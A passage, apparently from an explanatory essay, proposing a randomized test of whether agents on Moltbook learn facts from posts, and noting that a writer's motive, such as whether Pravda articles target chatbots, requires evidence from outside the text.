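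Moltbook could run a similar test. It could show a post containing a true, checkable fact, such as the name of a harmful skill, to a random half of its agents, and later ask all of them about it. If more agents in that half knew the answer, the post must have taught some of them. The random choice would make the result valid even if nobody knew which agents had people behind them.

Neither test would reveal why somebody wrote a page or post. A Pravda article, for example, could be meant for chatbots, search engines or the few people who read it. Establishing the motive requires evidence from outside the text, such as payment records, internal messages or an author's own account.
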